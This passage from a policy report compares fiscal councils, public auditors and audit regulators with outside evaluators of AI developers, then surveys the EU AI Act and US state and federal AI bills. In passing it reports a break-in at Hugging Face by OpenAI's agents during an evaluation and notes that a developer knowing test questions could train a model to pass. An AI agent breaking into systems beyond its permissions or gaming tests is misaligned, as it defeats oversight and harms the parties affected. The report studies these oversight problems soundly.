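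The constitution that took effect in 2012 then gave Hungary's council a veto over the budget, which formally made it one of the most powerful in the world. But the council had lost most of its ability to produce independent analysis, so there was much less reason to trust its approval. The IMF dataset still lists it as a single council that began in 2009. Researchers who check only whether a country has a council can easily miss a change like this.

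### The early release and the OBR's critics

The OBR damaged its own reputation on 26 November 2025. About an hour before Rachel Reeves was due to present her Budget, outsiders could download the OBR's forecast, with details of her measures, from an unprotected link on its website (Paul, 2025, *UK's OBR publishes economic outlook ahead of Reeves' budget speech*). The OBR had not advertised the link. The pound and government bond prices briefly jumped.

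The OBR's non-executive members investigated with help from Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre. According to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026), the non-executives also have to assess every year whether the OBR has done its work impartially and with complete discretion. Hughes resigned on 1 December, five days after the release (HM Treasury, *Update on the Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, 2025).

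The forecast's release was clearly a serious failure, whether or not the forecast was right. A body with a legal right to sensitive information also has to protect it, and the OBR does this with a small staff, which numbered 55 in March 2026. It is therefore reasonable for AI developers to fear that evaluators will leak trade secrets, whether the evaluators get access by invitation or by law.

The timing was bad because the OBR was already unpopular with parts of the governing party. Its decision to lower its productivity forecast was likely to leave Reeves with a large gap to fill in the public finances. City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* reports that one Labour MP suggested the OBR had timed the downgrade for "political reasons". Reeves also complained about the timing of the downgrade, though she said she wouldn't "duck that challenge". The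 OBR did have past errors to correct, having reported in July that, over five years, it had overestimated growth by 0.7 percentage points and underestimated borrowing by as much as 3.1% of national income.

The Treasury Committee's power to refuse consent made it harder for a government to use Hughes's departure to install a friendlier forecaster. The committee approved Jonathan Haskel, an economics professor, as the new chair in July 2026. The two remaining members led the OBR in the meantime.

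The committee also held an inquiry into the OBR, which it describes in *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). It rejected calls for fundamental reform and warned politicians not to blame the forecaster for difficult decisions, according to its press release, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026). Meg Hillier, its chair, said small changes in the OBR's forecasts matter so much because Chancellors leave themselves "razor-thin margins".

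The Budget of 28 October 2026 suggests that the OBR's role survived the scandal intact. John Healey, the new Chancellor, told Parliament that the OBR put his margin against his main borrowing target at £15 billion. It had been £23.6 billion in March, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). Healey did not dispute the lower number, and defended using part of the margin to absorb the effects of the Iran war. LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (2026) reports that the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell very slightly that day. Forecasters had expected a margin of about that size, so investors had little reason to panic.

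### Where the comparison with AI holds and breaks

The OBR and an AI evaluator each check an organisation that owns the data, often owns the models used to interpret it, and employs far more people than they do. A statutory right to documents would not remove this disadvantage, as the missing £9.5 billion shows.

Councils have a big advantage because their forecasts can be proved wrong quickly. Within a year or two, official statistics show what the government spent and borrowed. The OBR publishes its own comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. *Differences in successive current spending forecasts* reports that early official data suggested the OBR's March 2024 forecast had underestimated one category of spending by £13.3 billion. A council that kept skewing its forecasts to please ministers would build up a record of errors in the same direction, so q is high in the reputation condition.

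No statistics office publishes the true risk that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, so claims about that risk are hard to score. Other AI claims are easier. A developer could predict how many security incidents it will have next year, or how well its next model will do on a given test, and an evaluator with access to the records could compare the prediction with the result. Such scores would give some evidence of the developer's candour and judgement, but little evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes.

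Governments also borrow from lenders who care about the same thing as the council. Bondholders lose money if public finances turn out worse than ministers claimed, so they have a reason to read the OBR's report, and they can sell within minutes. The UK has to keep selling new bonds, so when bondholders sell, the government pays higher interest on new borrowing almost at once. Anthropic's investors had no such reason to punish the company over METR's finding in November, since faster AI research may be good for profits.

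In one respect, a legal right to information could work better against an AI developer than against a government, because a developer can lobby against a law but can't repeal it. Hungary's ministers controlled the parliament that funded the council, and could get rid of its staff by passing a law. Penalties would also have more force against a developer, because a fine would come out of its profits. A fine on the Treasury for withholding the £9.5 billion would only have moved public money from one account to another.

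## Public auditors and audit regulators: inspection backed by law

Fiscal councils mostly judge how a government plans to use its money, while supreme audit institutions examine how officials have already used it. Supreme audit institutions also usually have more staff and wider rights to see files. Audit regulators inspect the private firms that audit companies, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing. Audit institutions and regulators can both demand information that an AI evaluator has to ask for, though the people they examine have sometimes refused to cooperate or deceived them.

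### The British auditor's right to documents

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) works for the Comptroller and Auditor General, who reports to Parliament. Under the *National Audit Act 1983*, the Comptroller may examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources, but may not question the merits of its policy aims. According to *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (NAO, 2016), the Comptroller also decides whether and when to carry out these examinations. A department therefore can't avoid one by refusing to sign a contract.

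Section 8 of the Act (*Part II Economy, Efficiency and Effectiveness Examinations*) gives the Comptroller a right to documents and explanations much like the OBR's. The right generally covers only documents that the examined body controls. New Zealand's auditor-general can demand documents from "any person", according to *Principle FOUR*, a guide from PASAI, the association of Pacific public auditors.

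For years the NAO could examine the BBC, the public broadcaster, only by agreement. Accountancy Age's *Government reneges on NAO-BBC pledge* (2011) lists the objections that Amyas Morse, then Comptroller, had to the terms offered. He would have to tell the BBC's governing trust before settling his work programme. His reports would reach Parliament through the trust and the culture secretary, and either might redact a report or decline to publish it. AI evaluators made much the same complaints in 2026. The culture secretary refused to give the NAO statutory access, but a new royal charter made the Comptroller the BBC's external auditor from 2017.

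The Ministry of Defence once failed to volunteer information that the NAO needed, as the Treasury did with the OBR. In February 2022, a spreadsheet with 33,000 lines of data on Afghans seeking refuge in Britain was emailed to someone outside government. The ministry discovered the breach in August 2023, according to The Independent. The government then obtained a super-injunction, a court order that bans people from reporting even that the order exists, and began a secret evacuation.

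The ministry told one NAO audit director that there was a secret matter, but it did not tell the Comptroller about the data loss. It cited the super-injunction as its reason, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2025). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the ministry had failed in its responsibility to enable scrutiny, according to WiredGov. The committee wanted a protocol for telling the auditor about any future super-injunction.

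Once the secret became public, the NAO could at least report what it had been unable to verify. It announced in *MoD does not know exact cost to date of Afghan data breach* that the Ministry of Defence had not given it enough evidence to be confident in an £850 million cost estimate.

### Walker v. Cheney

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has a stronger right on paper because it can go to court. If an agency withholds records, the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, first makes a formal written request. After 20 days without access, he can report the refusal to the president, Congress and others. After another 20 days, he can sue. He can't sue if the records concern certain intelligence activities, if another law exempts them, or if the president or the White House budget director certifies that disclosing certain kinds of records would substantially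 impair the government's work.

GAO has had the power to sue since 1980, but no Comptroller General used it until David Walker did in 2002. His case, *Walker v. Cheney*, arose from an energy policy task force chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney. According to the opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, two congressmen believed that the task force had met privately with outsiders, including political donors, and asked GAO to find out who had attended.

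GAO began its investigation in May 2001. Cheney's office supplied some expense records and, later, the names of six staff members, but argued that GAO had no authority to investigate the task force. GAO said the records did not explain what the money was for. Walker dropped his request for minutes and notes, but he still wanted to know who had met whom, when, and at what cost, and how the task force had chosen its guests. Neither the president nor the budget director issued the certificate that could have blocked the suit.

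The judge dismissed the case in December 2002, 19 months after the investigation began. He held that Walker lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because Walker had suffered no personal and concrete injury. He also noted that neither chamber of Congress nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorised the suit. He did not decide whether Cheney had to hand over the records. GAO announced in February 2003 that it would not appeal, and the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the ruling could significantly reduce GAO's leverage over the executive branch.

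*Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, which appeared on a House oversight committee's website, argues that the court's reasoning would also stop the head of the Environmental Protection Agency from enforcing environmental law, because that official's interest is just as "institutional" as GAO's. The comparison is imperfect because the agency belongs to the executive branch, whose job under the constitution is to enforce the law, while GAO works for the legislature.

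In 2017, Congress tried to repair the damage to GAO's power to sue for records. The U.S. Code section *Availability of information and inspection of records* now expressly authorises the Comptroller General to sue for them and requires courts to recognise that authority. But Congress can't waive the Constitution's limits on who may sue, so a judge could still dismiss GAO's lawsuit.

The ruling has limited bearing on AI because it concerned one branch of government suing another, while courts routinely hear cases that regulators bring against companies. GAO can subpoena some records held outside the federal government, and a court can punish anyone who disobeys an order to produce them. A regulator with a clear statutory right to an AI developer's records would be in a much better position than Walker was.

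### Refusals in 2026

GAO usually gets information by negotiating or by asking members of Congress for help. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that agencies have resisted GAO under presidents of both parties. Under President Biden, the Department of Education regularly delayed giving GAO information, so it had to ask members of Congress to intervene.

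On 29 September 2026, GAO published an 18-month audit of whether staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had handled sensitive government data safely. All six agencies in the audit failed to provide records that GAO needed. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* reports that three cited ongoing lawsuits or the nature of the information, and a fourth denied that GAO could audit it at the request of a committee's senior minority member. GAO replied that none of this diminished its statutory right.

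Two of the agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told GAO that they had found no security or privacy incidents involving their DOGE teams. According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, GAO could not verify this because neither agency gave it access to the systems that track incidents. But GAO could name the agencies that had refused and list what was missing, which METR could not have done if a company had silently left its four-company pilot.

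### Advice without orders

Most supreme audit institutions can recommend changes but not order them, though South Africa's auditor-general can take binding remedial action in some cases. Agencies still follow much of the advice. GAO's *Performance* page reports that US agencies had implemented 78% of its past recommendations in the 2026 financial year, just below the 80% target. The rate was 77% in 2025. Earlier rates were between 70% and 77% but aren't directly comparable, because GAO only began to measure implementation over five years in 2025.

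That is a high rate for a body that can't compel anyone, but it may exaggerate GAO's influence. Agencies would have made some of the changes anyway. The rate also counts a minor correction to a form the same as a major reform, and GAO chooses what to recommend. The rate excludes problems that GAO couldn't find because an agency withheld the evidence.

GAO may choose not to sue over a finding even when it has the power to. US law restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved, and the Comptroller General can sue to have it released. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) reports that GAO has found 12 violations by the Trump administration's budget office. But Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To 'Ram Through' His Ally* reported in November that GAO had not sued over any of them.

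### Protecting the auditor

In 2007, the world association of supreme audit institutions, INTOSAI, set out eight principles of independence in its Mexico Declaration:

1. an effective legal framework that governments apply in practice;
2. independent heads, with secure tenure and legal immunity for their normal work;
3. a broad mandate and full discretion in carrying it out;
4. unrestricted access to information;
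5. a right and a duty to report on their work;
6. freedom to decide what to report and when, and to publish it;
7. effective ways to follow up recommendations;
8. control over their own management, with enough money and staff.

Few AI evaluators could claim to meet even half of these principles. But the principles don't bind governments, and a country can write one into law without following it. Legislators in Australia and New Zealand have not excluded particular documents from their auditors' access rights. Attempts to restrict access there have traditionally come from officials, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Access and Disclosure* (2024).

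GAO's leadership is a current test of the second principle. The Comptroller General, who leads GAO, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. By law, a ten-member commission recommends at least three candidates to the president. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that this step did not take place before President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office. GAO has repeatedly ruled against that office. Ueland said he would be nonpartisan and was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody".

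A Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December 2026, but the full Senate had not yet voted. The day before the committee vote, 540 former GAO employees warned in a letter that if one party considers the leadership partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss", according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. If that happened, GAO would keep its legal powers, but its findings would persuade fewer people, and it relies on persuasion to get most of its recommendations adopted.

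The 15-year term would then weaken independence, because it would protect a partisan head as securely as an impartial one. GAO also has fewer staff, although it avoided a proposed 40% budget cut. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reports that the agency's 2027 budget request would fund about 450 fewer full-time posts than it had in late 2024, a fall of 10%.

### A regulator for auditors

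Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The board is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC, the federal regulator of financial markets. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), Congress tasked the board with registering accounting firms, setting auditing standards, inspecting firms and punishing those that break the rules.

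Registration gives the board much of its power. An accounting firm must register with the board to audit companies listed in the United States, so a firm that lost its registration would lose all those clients. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose a sample of audits, usually concentrating on risky ones. They read the auditors' working papers, question the staff, and judge whether the evidence was good enough to support the firm's opinion.

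A firm that refuses to cooperate can lose its registration. The board can also fine firms and individuals or bar people from the profession. Its largest fine so far was $25 million, imposed in 2024 on KPMG's Dutch firm for widespread cheating on training tests and for misleading investigators.

A typical inspection report has a public part and a confidential part. In the public part, the board describes serious faults in particular audits without naming the audited companies. The confidential part covers faults in the firm's quality controls, such as poor supervision or training. By law, these criticisms stay secret if the firm fixes the faults to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise the board can publish them.

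The delay gives a firm a good reason to fix its problems, and makes the firm less likely to fight every criticism for fear of bad publicity. But it can keep investors uninformed for years. In October 2011, the board published criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a report it had completed in May 2008. An equally long delay would be worse for AI. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so after a year the criticised model might have few users left.

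The board must also keep its disciplinary cases confidential until it reaches a settlement or a final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, complained in March that accounting firms therefore "slow roll" cases to delay disclosure for years (National Law Review, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2026). A law that gives a developer time to fix a fault in secret would need a deadline that the developer can't extend by arguing.

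### Whether inspections improve audits

Inspections began after a series of scandals and alongside other reforms, so the improvement in American audits since 2002 could have several causes. Foreign companies with US-listed shares offer a better comparison. Their auditors must also register with the board, which is supposed to inspect them all, but some governments barred its inspectors.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not, using three signs of audit quality. Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive. They also reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a client's financial controls. Their clients showed less earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to make profits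 look better.

Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began, so the first group was probably not already more careful. The gap appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. But governments that barred the inspectors may have differed from the others in ways that affected audits only later. Auditors who fear an inspector may also issue unnecessary warnings to protect themselves, though that alone would not explain why clients' accounts showed less manipulation.

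This study is more directly relevant to AI than research on fiscal councils because it comes close to isolating the effect of inspectors' access. Under American law, the board had authority over both groups, but its inspectors could visit only one of them. The right to inspect seems to have had less effect where the board could not use it.

Other research supports this. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that used foreign auditors and had no shares listed in the United States. The board didn't inspect these companies' audits, yet they improved after it first inspected the auditor, beyond the effect of expecting an inspection. Firms evidently changed how they worked in general, not only on the audits that inspectors might see.

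DeFond and Lennox (2016), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found results consistent with inspections improving audits of companies' financial controls, because firms corrected the faults inspectors found. They had reasons to expect less. The PCAOB does not choose audits at random, so fixing the faults it finds might do little for a firm's other work. Better audits can also raise fees and produce unwelcome opinions, and either might lead a client to dismiss the auditor.

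Investors also seem to have trusted company accounts more once regulators began inspecting auditors. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) studies this using differences in when inspections began to affect each company. It found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profits after inspections took effect, as expected if investors trusted the accounts more. Legal inspection can therefore add to an auditor's reputation as well as replace it.

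China eventually let the inspectors in after Congress threatened to ban Chinese companies' shares from American exchanges. Under a 2020 law, the ban would apply if the board couldn't inspect the companies' auditors for three years in a row, which Congress later cut to two. In 2022, inspectors got full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong for the first time. They examined eight audits and found serious faults in seven. The board tends to pick risky audits, so such faults may be less common across all Chinese audits, but the result suggests that serious faults had gone undetected without inspection.

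### The stolen inspection lists

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had done badly in inspections and could not refuse them, so some of its staff tried to find out in advance which of its audits the board would inspect. In 2015, the firm hired a board employee who brought confidential information about the planned inspections. Other board employees later leaked more lists of audits to be inspected. One of them moved to KPMG, and another hoped for a job there.

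KPMG staff then improved the files for the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 300 of them poor, and inspectors choose 50 at random. They should find about 15 poor ones. If the firm has the list in advance, it can repair those 15 and appear to have no poor audits, while leaving the other 285 as they are.

A KPMG partner who received leaked information in early 2017 raised the alarm. The firm reported the leak to the authorities and fired several people. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle the case and charges that its staff had cheated on training exams.

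The board had legal access, its own standards and the power to punish, but it hired from the same pool of specialists as the firms it inspected. AI evaluators have the same hiring problem. They also have similar secrets to protect, since a developer that knew the test questions in advance could train its model to pass the test without changing anything else.

### The board under pressure

The board funds most of its work with fees from listed companies and brokers rather than accounting firms, so a firm can't punish a critical inspector by withholding money. However, the SEC appoints the board's members and has to approve its budget. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has also been able to dismiss members at will.

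In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The board's budget then fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026, according to the SEC (2026), and the chair's pay fell by 52%. In November, the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC approves it, the budget will have shrunk by about 12% in two years.

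In January 2026, the SEC also appointed a new chair of the audit regulator, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. Logothetis spent forty years at EY, another of the four largest firms, and retired in 2019. His career gives him detailed knowledge of the business, but it also means that a former insider now leads the industry's regulator. SEC chairman Paul Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" (SEC, 2026).

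In June, the new board proposed dropping parts of its 2024 quality control standards, including a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board planned to close its office for investors' interests. The SEC has also set up its own group to pursue auditor misconduct, and that group may take over much of the board's enforcement work.

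Some of this may be harmless or even useful. The SEC can investigate without being bound by the board's secrecy rules, and Atkins argues that regulators should weigh benefits to investors against burdens on business. The board also keeps its statutory powers, but the people who set its budget and appoint its members can weaken them in practice.

### Wirecard

Germany tried a softer system for checking listed companies' accounts. From 2005, a private body called the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel made the first check, and companies could choose whether to cooperate. If a company refused or disputed the panel's findings, the state financial regulator, BaFin, could take over and use legal powers. The idea was that most companies would rather talk privately with experts than face an official investigation.

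Wirecard, a payments company, joined Germany's main share index in 2018. In early 2019, the Financial Times reported allegations of false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office. BaFin asked the panel to examine the company's accounts that February. The panel had only about fifteen staff for all of Germany's listed companies, and no power to search offices or seize documents. It had still not reported its findings sixteen months later, when Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. The company filed for insolvency within days.

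A voluntary examination suits a company that has made an honest mistake, because both sides want to correct it. A company committing fraud can accept the examination, answer slowly and supply false papers. A regulator that steps in only when a company refuses to cooperate can't catch this. The German system relied mostly on the threat of the regulator stepping in, which Wirecard could avoid by seeming to cooperate.

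BaFin's own conduct suggests that the panel's lack of power was only part of the problem. The law allowed BaFin to take over if it had serious doubts about the panel's work, but it waited. Meanwhile, it banned investors for two months from betting on a fall in Wirecard's share price, and filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists. Some of its staff were trading in Wirecard's shares. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, later criticised both bodies and questioned BaFin's independence from the finance ministry. BaFin's president lost his job in January 2021.

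EY had also approved Wirecard's accounts for a decade, and as statutory auditor it had a legal right to see the books. According to the Financial Times, for several years EY did not directly ask a Singapore bank whether the bank held large sums for Wirecard.

One of the checks that exposed Wirecard was voluntary. Under pressure from investors, its supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the allegations. The following April, Wirecard published KPMG's report, which said that KPMG had been unable to verify much of the company's reported profit for 2016 to 2018 and had not received all the documents it needed. The share price fell by about a quarter that day. KPMG's report could have this effect without legal powers because Wirecard could not easily suppress it and investors understood what missing documents might mean.

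A law passed in 2021 abolished the old arrangement from the start of 2022.

| | Until the end of 2021 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the accounts | The private panel first, then BaFin if necessary | BaFin alone |
| Access | Voluntary cooperation with the panel; BaFin could compel answers once it took over | BaFin can compel answers from the start, and search premises with a court's permission |
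| Publication | BaFin could order a company to publish errors once an examination had found them | BaFin can also announce that it is examining a named company, if this is in the public interest |

BaFin can no longer wait for the panel to finish, and a company gains less by pretending to cooperate. Earlier announcements also let investors learn of a possible problem while they can still act on it. But BaFin's powers don't extend to a bank in Manila, so it would still need help from foreign authorities to trace money there. AI developers could create similar difficulties by keeping staff or computers in several countries.

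The effect of BaFin's new powers is hard to isolate because Germany also changed BaFin's leadership and rules on staff share trading at about the same time, and tightened the rules for private auditors. Frauds as large as Wirecard are so rare that several years without another would prove little. The panel's failure is good evidence that an examiner without compulsory powers can struggle against a company determined to deceive it. It is weaker evidence that BaFin would have caught Wirecard with the powers it has now, because in 2019 BaFin was more suspicious of the journalists than of the company.

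## Laws that give authorities power over AI developers

Germany strengthened BaFin only after Wirecard had collapsed, but the European Union and several American states have already passed laws on the most capable AI models, and Congress is considering one. Most of these laws have not yet been tested in a serious dispute, so their texts are better evidence of the powers authorities have than of how they will use them.

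### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

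Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. The OBR's right to information is not backed by such a penalty.

If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses, or through other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so it could send a team like METR's to examine a model even if the developer objects. But neither article mentions a right to search offices or sit among the staff, so an evaluator that a developer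 has invited in may learn more about the company's daily practice.

Article 90 allows a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of the developers, to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its work.

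After an unfavourable evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, which no private evaluator can do.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a corrective measure, so a developer can't reduce its maximum fine by hiding evidence. It might still choose to pay the fine if revealing the evidence would mean losing the right to sell its main product in Europe.

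The Act has two important gaps. First, it applies to models on the EU market, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start) exclude some models that a company uses only internally. A developer could argue that an experimental model is outside the Act until it goes on sale. Second, these articles don't require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings, and Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets, so Europeans may never learn why the AI Office was satisfied with a model.

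### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further, but it is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance another way.

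Signatories of the Code's safety chapter promise to test their riskiest models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders test them too. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked early enough for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as a reasonable search. The exception for failed searches is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

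After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators follow rules on matters such as users' data and responsible disclosure of weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research worried about losing future access when they edited their report on the Hugging Face break-in. This promise would help with that, but developers choose their evaluators, so they can still quietly pick someone else next time. The Code also leaves developers and evaluators to agree on pay.

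By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months, which is very little time for a contested case. It opened proceedings against the social network X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine. It fined X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

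California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, a subject the EU Act covers less clearly.

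SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, though it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the law, and only the state's attorney general can sue. However, no official or auditor has a routine duty to check whether the statements are true. The attorney general would usually need a leak, an accident or a whistleblower (whom the law protects) to know what to investigate.

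The law handles redactions better than many of the contracts evaluators have signed. A developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the justification was honest.

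The duty to report incidents looks weaker. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger it, because California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in happened during an evaluation, and nobody died. Legislators probably wanted to avoid a flood of trivial reports, but the definition is too narrow to give officials warning of the next accident, since it excludes the best-known AI accident of the year.

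New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

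Illinois went furthest on outside checks. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies a requirement for independent third-party audits as the main feature that distinguishes the state's SB 315 from the California and New York laws. The audits are annual and start in 2028. A developer there can no longer quietly decline an audit, but it could still train a model, use it internally and replace it between two audits.

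Two California bills from 2025 addressed the auditors themselves. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by them. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that a developer with a certificate have a defence against lawsuits over harm from the model. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without requiring it. But because one certificate could protect a developer against many lawsuits, a lenient certifier would have been very valuable to developers, and much would have depended on how strictly the attorney general policed the certifiers.

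### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law. The federal reviews under June's executive order are voluntary, and officials drafted the framework for them in August but did not publish it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts fine-tuning as well as the original training towards this total, so a developer could not avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

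The bill's checks depend on the developer's size. According to PolicyRisk, a "large" developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an Amuse on X opinion piece that is wary of the bill, explains that large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. It adds that very large ones would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework itself would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses the model internally.

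The second check would fill a gap in the White House Accord, which asks an outsider only whether the company's controls work as intended.

The developer would still hire its own verifier, as companies hire their financial auditors, but the verifier would need a licence from the Department of Commerce. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model and campaigns for it, emphasises that the government could revoke the licence if the verifier's work proved unreliable. In the reputation condition, this raises V, because a verifier that covers up for one developer could lose all its licensed work. The threat still depends on q, the chance that somebody discovers the cover-up. The bill would also require GAO to report every year on whether the market has enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

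Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it would not write detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could change their tests as models change, and Congress wouldn't have to pass a new act each time. But two verifiers could set quite different standards for "adequate", and a developer would prefer the easier one. The department could prevent this only if it had enough experts to compare the verifiers' work.

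The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the act's reporting requirements and penalties. Developers would publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and report critical incidents to an under secretary at Commerce. Large developers would also have to report any catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and enforce the law alongside the federal government. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost a developer at the $5 billion threshold up to $365 million, or about 7% of its annual revenue.

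The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one it uses only internally, if a catastrophe were imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. For example, a verifier might report that a developer's protection against theft is poor when nobody is about to steal the model. An emergency order would be hard to justify then, even though that is the best time to fix the problem.

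| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets non-public information | The Commission, on demand, including access to models | The state's emergency office, through developers' own reports | The Department of Commerce and attorneys general who opt in, through reports |
| Who examines the developer | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Nobody as a matter of routine | Auditors and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier |
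| What the public sees | No guaranteed publication of evaluation results | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions that the developer must justify | Model reports, with redactions |
| What can follow | Withdrawal of the model; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension |

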